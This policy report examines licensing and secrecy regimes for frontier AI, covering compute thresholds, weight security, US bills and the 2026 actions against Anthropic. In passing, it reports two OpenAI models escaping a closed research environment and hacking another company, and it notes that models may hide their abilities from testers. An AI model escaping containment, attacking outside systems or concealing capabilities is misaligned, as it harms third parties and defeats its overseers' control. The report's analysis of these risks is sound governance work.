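# Government control of AI chips, algorithms and publication under licensed closed development

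## What is licensed closed development, and why would it reach chips, algorithms and publication?

Licensed closed development is a proposed regime for governing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Only developers with a state licence may build such models, and they must keep the finished models and the key methods behind them secret. The proposals it draws on date from 2023 onwards, and most begin with the licence. But enforcing the licence soon involves the state in the chips used to train models, research into better methods, and what researchers may publish.

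### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Its developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people are needed to supply and combine. The data are the text, images and computer code the model learns from. The algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

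During training, the chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A language model usually learns first to predict the next word or part of a word, and further training then shapes its behaviour. Running a trained model is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it without repeating the training. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through the developer's service.

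Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that it performs. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an outside estimate of around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic. In its calculation, 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for three months at 40% of peak speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown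 about fivefold a year since 2020.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

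### The regime and its alternatives

Licensed closed development combines a licensing requirement with a secrecy requirement, and either could exist without the other. A state could license developers and still let them publish their models' weights after passing tests. The leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models private without being required to, but this is a commercial choice they could reverse, and the regime would make it mandatory. The secrecy requirement can vary in strictness. *Policy Approaches*, from the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists bans on wide distribution of weights, export controls on them, licences for firms that receive them, and limits on access even through a web interface.

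There are four alternatives to licensed closed development. Under light regulation with open release, companies build what they like and many publish the weights. Microsoft (2026) defends much of this position in a letter on open-weight models, arguing that premature restrictions on them would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. A single government project would bring frontier development under one national authority. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an American version in which the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide.

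An international joint project would pool the work among states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would concentrate frontier training at heavily secured facilities. Belfield thinks it could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than rival projects run by large technology companies or single states. The last alternative is a halt, under which nobody trains more capable models until researchers can show that continuing is safe. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favour a halt. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks using present methods to build AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction.

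Compared with these, licensed closed development keeps private companies competing, but the state decides which companies may enter the competition and what they may release.

### Where the idea came from

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case that much of the later work builds on. They gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed; developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use; and models spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to license the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. They made these proposals tentatively, warning of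 overregulation and conceding that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such a licence would cover.

Belfield proposed introducing licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. A further decision would come before release. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the chips for a frontier run. Scrutiny would start at 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold no training run had passed when Belfield wrote. In Epoch AI's data, Grok-3 became the first model to pass it in February 2025, and the institute extrapolates that around 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027.

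More proposals followed, though not all of them called for a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counted five to ten American firms building frontier systems and argued that regulation should, at least for now, mainly reduce uncertainty about the risks. Other proposals would also ban the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Two of these, by Miotti and by Aguirre, require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. If the estimate for Mythos is right, the largest models have already reached the top of the range between those two thresholds.

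By mid-2026, AI licensing had become a subject of American policy. OpenAI published a regulatory framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it specified how it would override other laws far more fully than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or appoint assessors. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as having the components of a licensing regime, except that developers take part voluntarily. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that month to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* declared that AI licensing had arrived in a form nobody had asked for.

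### The risks that supporters cite

Misuse is the risk that licensed closed development is best suited to address. Anderljung and colleagues feared that models could help a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, or mount highly destructive cyberattacks. A developer can monitor a closed model, refuse requests and withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The usual reply is that society can live with widely available models if it invests in defence. Barnett and Scher doubt that this works for biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against.

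Supporters also cite loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure in support of a draft treaty.

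The remaining worry is losing a national lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One theft of model weights, or one openly published method, could erase much of a lead that small. Secrecy therefore appeals to people who don't particularly fear AI but want their own country to have the best of it.

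Barnett and Scher rated four scenarios against the risks that concern them, but did not rate licensed closed development or a joint international project. One of the four scenarios is a standoff in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
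| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are judgements by two authors who favour a halt, but one comparison bears directly on licensing. A national project, with its tight security, scores low on misuse but high on loss of control, because keeping weights secret does not make a model act as its developer intends. The regime's only safeguard against loss of control is the licence itself, which helps only if the licensing authority can recognise an unsafe training run and is willing to refuse it. Scher and colleagues think no regulator can do this at present, because nobody knows how to reliably align very advanced AI with human aims. Belfield would answer that a run should not go ahead unless the regulator is assured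 that the risk is low. Given what is known today, applying that test strictly might turn licensing into a halt on all frontier training.

### Why a licence alone is not enough

A licence binds the companies that apply for one, but a developer without a licence could still buy chips and train a frontier model in secret, find a method that needs far fewer chips, or obtain a copy of someone else's trained weights. A state can stop the secret purchase much more easily than the other two.

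Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. Frontier training takes many thousands of them, usually in large data centres that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Few companies make these chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machines for making them. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on these properties. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these properties. They can be copied at almost no cost, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's.

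Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than storing or running one. *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At about four bits each, they take up roughly one and a half terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model of this size takes serious hardware, but far less than training it. Belfield argued that regulators need to watch only a handful of giants, because frontier training costs more than any academic group, open-source group or start-up can pay. That holds for training, but a group that could never pay for a training run can still use the model once its weights are released.

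Some of a model's ability can be copied even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model gains some of the stronger model's ability. Microsoft describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique that policymakers should not confuse with unlawful extraction from closed models. That distinction does little to help a secrecy regime, because every customer of a closed model receives its outputs.

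AI capability grows with both the amount of compute and the quality of the algorithms, so, as Scher and colleagues argue, a regime that limits only one leaves developers free to advance through the other. With better algorithms, developers need less training compute to reach a given capability, about a third as much each year on the estimate they use. A fixed licence threshold in FLOP therefore misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover. If the regulator only wants to supervise developers at the frontier, it can raise the threshold as the largest models grow and ignore the models below it. But keeping a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of general circulation is harder, because developers will eventually be able to build it with less compute than any fixed threshold. The regulator must then keep lowering the threshold or slow the spread of methods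 by restricting research, publication or both. A government that wants to protect a national lead also has reason to impose these restrictions, because a published method helps a rival as much as it helps the country where its inventors work.

The argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that it would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites. Sastry and colleagues add that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that controls on chips could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They would limit such controls to industrial-scale computing.

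### The MIRI draft agreement

Opponents of licensing wrote the most detailed text on how chip and research controls might fit together. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Mythos. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, so the treaty includes a small licensing regime for runs far below the frontier.

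MIRI's draft treaty would require states to move every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The treaty would also divide sensitive research into controlled work, which an international technical body would monitor and review, and banned work, which no member state could conduct, assist or share. The treaty's precedents include the American nuclear secrecy law of 1946. MIRI accepts that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist. Most licensing proposals only outline how to control chips and research, but the MIRI draft gives definitions, thresholds and inspection duties that a licensing authority could borrow or reject individually.

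## What would a licence cover, and who would grant it?

A state could require permission at several points in the making of a frontier model. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the American research institute RAND, names three, which are acquiring the hardware, training the model, and deploying it by giving outsiders access. A closed regime would also have to decide how to treat a developer's internal use of a finished model, which may begin long before it sells access, and whether the weights can ever leave the company. Smith leaves open how many licences this takes. A single licence could set conditions for every stage, or the data centre's owner and the developer could each hold their own. The government could also license deployment alone and ask at that point how the developer trained the model. Licensing only deployment saves paperwork, but it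 comes too late if a rival state has already stolen the model from a poorly secured data centre.

### One developer's application

A hypothetical company, Halden, wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Grok 4. It plans to rent 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of their peak speed would finish the run in about 72 days. No American law sets out a licensing procedure for Halden, but Smith's stages and the bills before Congress together give a fair idea of one.

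The firm that owns the chips applies first. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need a separate one to train there. Halden's data centre provider would have to show that the site and its hardware are secure enough for a frontier training run. A regulator looking for unlicensed training would also want to know who rents the chips and for how long.

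Halden then applies to train a model. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would have to submit a plan to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development began, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). No model exists yet to examine. Halden can test smaller models and extrapolate, but Smith notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities after training. Approval therefore has to rest mostly on what Halden will measure during the run, who will see the results, and which results will make it stop. If testers find halfway through the run that the model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and the licence doesn't specify what happens next, Halden and the regulator will have to negotiate while the rented chips sit idle,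 at a cost of $4.8 million a day, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

When the run ends, Halden's engineers will want to use the model themselves to write code and run experiments. A deployment licence would not cover this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. Yet a model can do harm before anyone releases it. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says this happened during an internal test of hacking ability, and that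 OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models. To get permission for internal use, Halden would need to show it can contain the model, watch what it does and switch it off.

For a deployment licence, Halden would submit a finished product. Smith would require rigorous evaluations, fixes for any problems they reveal, and a demonstration that the model behaves safely. Because testers will miss things, Halden would also have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs once customers have access, and report any new dangers. It might have to apply again when it changes the model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would leave the Commerce Department to write criteria for which changes count as substantial. If the criteria are too broad, a company that updates its model every few weeks will constantly be reapplying.

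Under licensed closed development, Halden could never publish the weights. The bills are more permissive. S. 2938 treats open release as one form of deployment, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it among the changes that may call for a new risk assessment. If a regulator considered applications for open release, it could not rely on Halden's refusals and monitoring, and Halden would have to show that the model stays safe after strangers have removed its safeguards and retrained it.

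### What should trigger the duty to apply?

A law must also tell companies whether they need a licence. Both S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10²⁵, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before spending any money, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the length of the training run.

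Compute is a rough guide to danger, however. S. 2938 covers any AI system above its threshold, so it would include a very large model that only forecast the weather. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by counting only models with broad training data and general uses. But it adds the compute of the original training run to that of later modifications, so a small firm that adapts another developer's open-weight model could arguably become a frontier developer.

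The same thresholds also miss more models as algorithms improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall outside the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 and only just within the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Distillation widens the gap in coverage, since the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute used to build a stronger model whose outputs trained the new one.

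A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act it may only raise it. The official in charge must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower it. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary may propose any new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Both rules protect small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its remit, but they also prevent the law from adapting quickly when a dangerous capability takes less compute to develop.

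Revenue and spending can also serve as triggers. The FRONTIER Act adds heavier duties for developers that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A third tier begins at revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier, Halden would stay in the bottom tier if it had raised $3 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing. It would then not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Such a company might be the kind that uses a powerful model internally for a long time before selling it.

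The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, sets its threshold by the price of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* puts it at more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on an H100, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed and utilisation assumed for Halden. If the hourly price fell to $1, the same sum would buy twice as much, so cheaper computing would raise the threshold in FLOP without any decision by the government. The bill provides for annual updates to its definitions, which could correct this.

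Capability thresholds are based directly on dangerous abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Deception is a poor threshold because many models already in use can write a convincing lie when asked. Small changes in wording can also affect which systems are covered. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the text they introduced as covering systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matched human performance would fall under the first definition but not the second.

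Capability tests can also miss what a model can do, because the tester may not find the right prompt, the model may do better with tools the tester didn't supply, or it may hide its abilities. And Halden cannot test a model it hasn't trained, so it cannot use a capability threshold alone to determine whether it needs permission to begin training. A sensible arrangement would use compute to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide what they may do next.

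In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure of capability. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards a condition for passing each limit. The limits would change over time. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came i-th in a text of N words, then

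perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, whereas models might suddenly start passing a test of weapons knowledge.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or chemistry while its predictions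 of ordinary text stay the same or get worse. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build the model that the limit was supposed to delay. Perplexity may help a regulator follow progress in the first stage of training, but as the only trigger for a licence it would miss the later training where developers now make many of their gains.

Legislators can also let a regulator define "advanced" AI and revise the definition over time. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the new department's secretary total authority over the definition, with a threshold that can change as the technology does. The 10²⁵ figure would then be only a starting point. Of all the triggers, this one handles algorithmic progress best but gives companies the least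 certainty. Halden might begin a training run that needs no charter and learn six weeks later that the run now needs one. A secretary could also widen the definition to catch a company that had fallen out of favour. Advance notice and published reasons would reduce both problems but make the definition somewhat slower to change.

### Keeping weights and methods secret

A closed regime fails if somebody steals the weights. Smith would therefore require secure facilities, limits on who can reach the model, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and hardware that protects the weights. How demanding these conditions should be depends on who the thief is. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

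| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

In the RAND report, level 3 is meant to stop an attack on the scale of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and level 5 an attack by a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends about level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that year used its own scale, on which the third level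 aimed to stop most attackers but not the best-resourced states. The companies chose these levels themselves. A government that wants to keep weights from rival states would have to require at least RAND's level 4, and probably level 5, which few private companies could reach without help from intelligence agencies.

The size of model weights helps the defender. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a thief would need 139 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights over the network. A company serving millions of customers must send out far more data than that, so it would need to separate the machines that hold the weights from those that handle public traffic, and check what passes between them.

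Algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because an engineer can explain an important training method in a few pages or in a conversation. Protecting them means limiting which employees know what, vetting those employees, and keeping some control over them after they leave. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are not citizens, so a licence that demanded clearances would exclude some of the people who developed the methods. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by leaving training methods off its list of what a developer's safety plan must cover. It does require large developers to describe how they secure unpublished weights and to report any theft of weights.

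Licensing can make the regulator a target for theft. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. A regulator that collected these from every frontier developer would hold a more valuable collection than any single company, and would need security at least as good as the developers'.

### What other approval systems offer

Governments already approve medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them, so drafters of an AI licence can draw on those systems. Each has a different standard for what counts as enough evidence.

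The American system for medicines puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. It moves from small trials to large ones, and must then give the Food and Drug Administration substantial evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act similarly treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the two sides balance when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. Trials on several thousand patients can show whether a common side effect is frequent enough to outweigh a drug's benefits, but nobody has a method for distinguishing a 0.05% chance of an AI catastrophe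 from a 0.2% chance, and in this example the decision depends on that difference.

Aviation regulators require far smaller probabilities, and manufacturers usually meet them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, then each aircraft. An airliner's designer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of individual parts, but a model's weights don't divide into parts with known failure rates.

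The FAA's experience is more useful on who does the checking. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, and Congress tightened that arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private checkers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a firm that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill partly addresses the worry about a company choosing its own examiner. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and one that approves an unsafe model can lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But Halden would still choose among them, and verifiers known for leniency might get more business.

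Nuclear licensing is the closest parallel to licensed closed development, because the danger begins inside the plant, before there is anything to sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a later one to operate it, and now also offers a combined licence. It examines the site, design, guards, staff and emergency plans, and stations inspectors at working plants. A regulator could license and inspect a frontier data centre in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for the model trained there, because its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a reactor, which physicists can calculate before anyone builds it. An AI licence could take its site and security rules from nuclear regulation and its staged testing from medicine, but neither offers a reliable test of whether a new model is safe.

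### The bills in Congress

Five measures would give the American government new powers over frontier models. They differ so much that it is misleading to call them all licensing.

| Measure | Trigger | Agency | Main powers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | 10²⁵ FLOP at first, with a definition the secretary can change | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause; charters for developers; approval before deployment | Up to 20 years in prison; ten-year bans from the industry |
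| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Energy | Compulsory testing programme; no deployment for those who stay out | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further duties by revenue and spending | Commerce | Licensed verifiers; emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $500 million in annual revenue and $100 million of compute | Homeland Security | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch, or $20 million for defying an order |
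| Senate draft, September 2026 | The most advanced capabilities | Unsettled | Duty of care; power to block a release | Unpublished |

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would license developers in the full sense. Stan reports that all work on advanced AI would stop when the bill became law and resume once the new department had staff and rules, and that any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter. According to Wilkins, the department would have complete access to companies' data centres and computer systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence alongside the charter system. Sanders and Casar's early summary adds a "corporate death penalty" and compares the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

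S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer could hand over everything the department asked for, receive alarming results, and still release the model. The programme is meant to gather evidence for permanent oversight. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for that oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and it would also develop options as drastic as nationalisation.

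The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers, but not developers, to hold licences. The government would step in only when it found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the commerce secretary could then restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

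Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can go ahead with a model unless the government objects, whereas a licence would make the developer wait for the government's approval. If officials are slow or lack expertise, a licence would delay harmless models, while the Act would let dangerous ones through.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also let developers train and release models without a licence. It would amend the Homeland Security Act to make certain companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down. According to Politico, the events that could lead to an order under the bill include an AI concealing its capabilities, a loss of control, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. A developer cannot shut down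 copies of a model on other people's computers, so the bill might discourage covered companies from publishing weights unless the detailed rules made an exception.

The Senate draft would go further when a model is released. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators are the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of mid-September, they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

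Each possible licensing agency would bring different strengths. Smith points to Commerce's experience with export controls and AI testing, and to Energy's national laboratories, supercomputers and long practice in guarding nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI, but would have to hire its experts from the industry it regulated. Smith thinks speed may matter most, and a new agency would be slow to start because it would have to recruit all its staff. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that delay would also prolong the pause.

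Legislators have proposed different bodies for this role. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier House draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body within Commerce, certify verifiers. The FRONTIER Act assigns that job to a new under secretary.

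Congress has passed none of these bills. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on S. 2938 after its referral to committee on 29 September 2025. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nothing further. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act that same day, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, though moderate Democrats have not yet committed to it. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

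## How have governments controlled the release of frontier models so far?

In 2026 the American government restricted access to three frontier models without a licensing law. It used export controls against Anthropic, made an informal request to OpenAI, and then wrote a review framework that it did not publish. China has screened public AI services under published rules since 2023. Neither government requires a licence to train a frontier model.

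### Mythos and the executive order

With both Mythos and GPT-2, the developer decided who got the model first. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald, the company warned about the model's hacking capabilities and held it back from wide release. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. OpenAI had earlier staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, when it feared that people would use the technology for disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

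After Mythos, the White House wanted a part in decisions about releasing frontier models. Officials argued for weeks over how strict the process should be and whether to make it mandatory. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the order with a May draft that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

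The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order uses no compute threshold.

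Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The government has relied on this disclaimer ever since. It stops officials from treating the section as a source of licensing power, but it does not ban licensing, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

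### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's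 own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company announced that it would disable both models for everyone, including American customers, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

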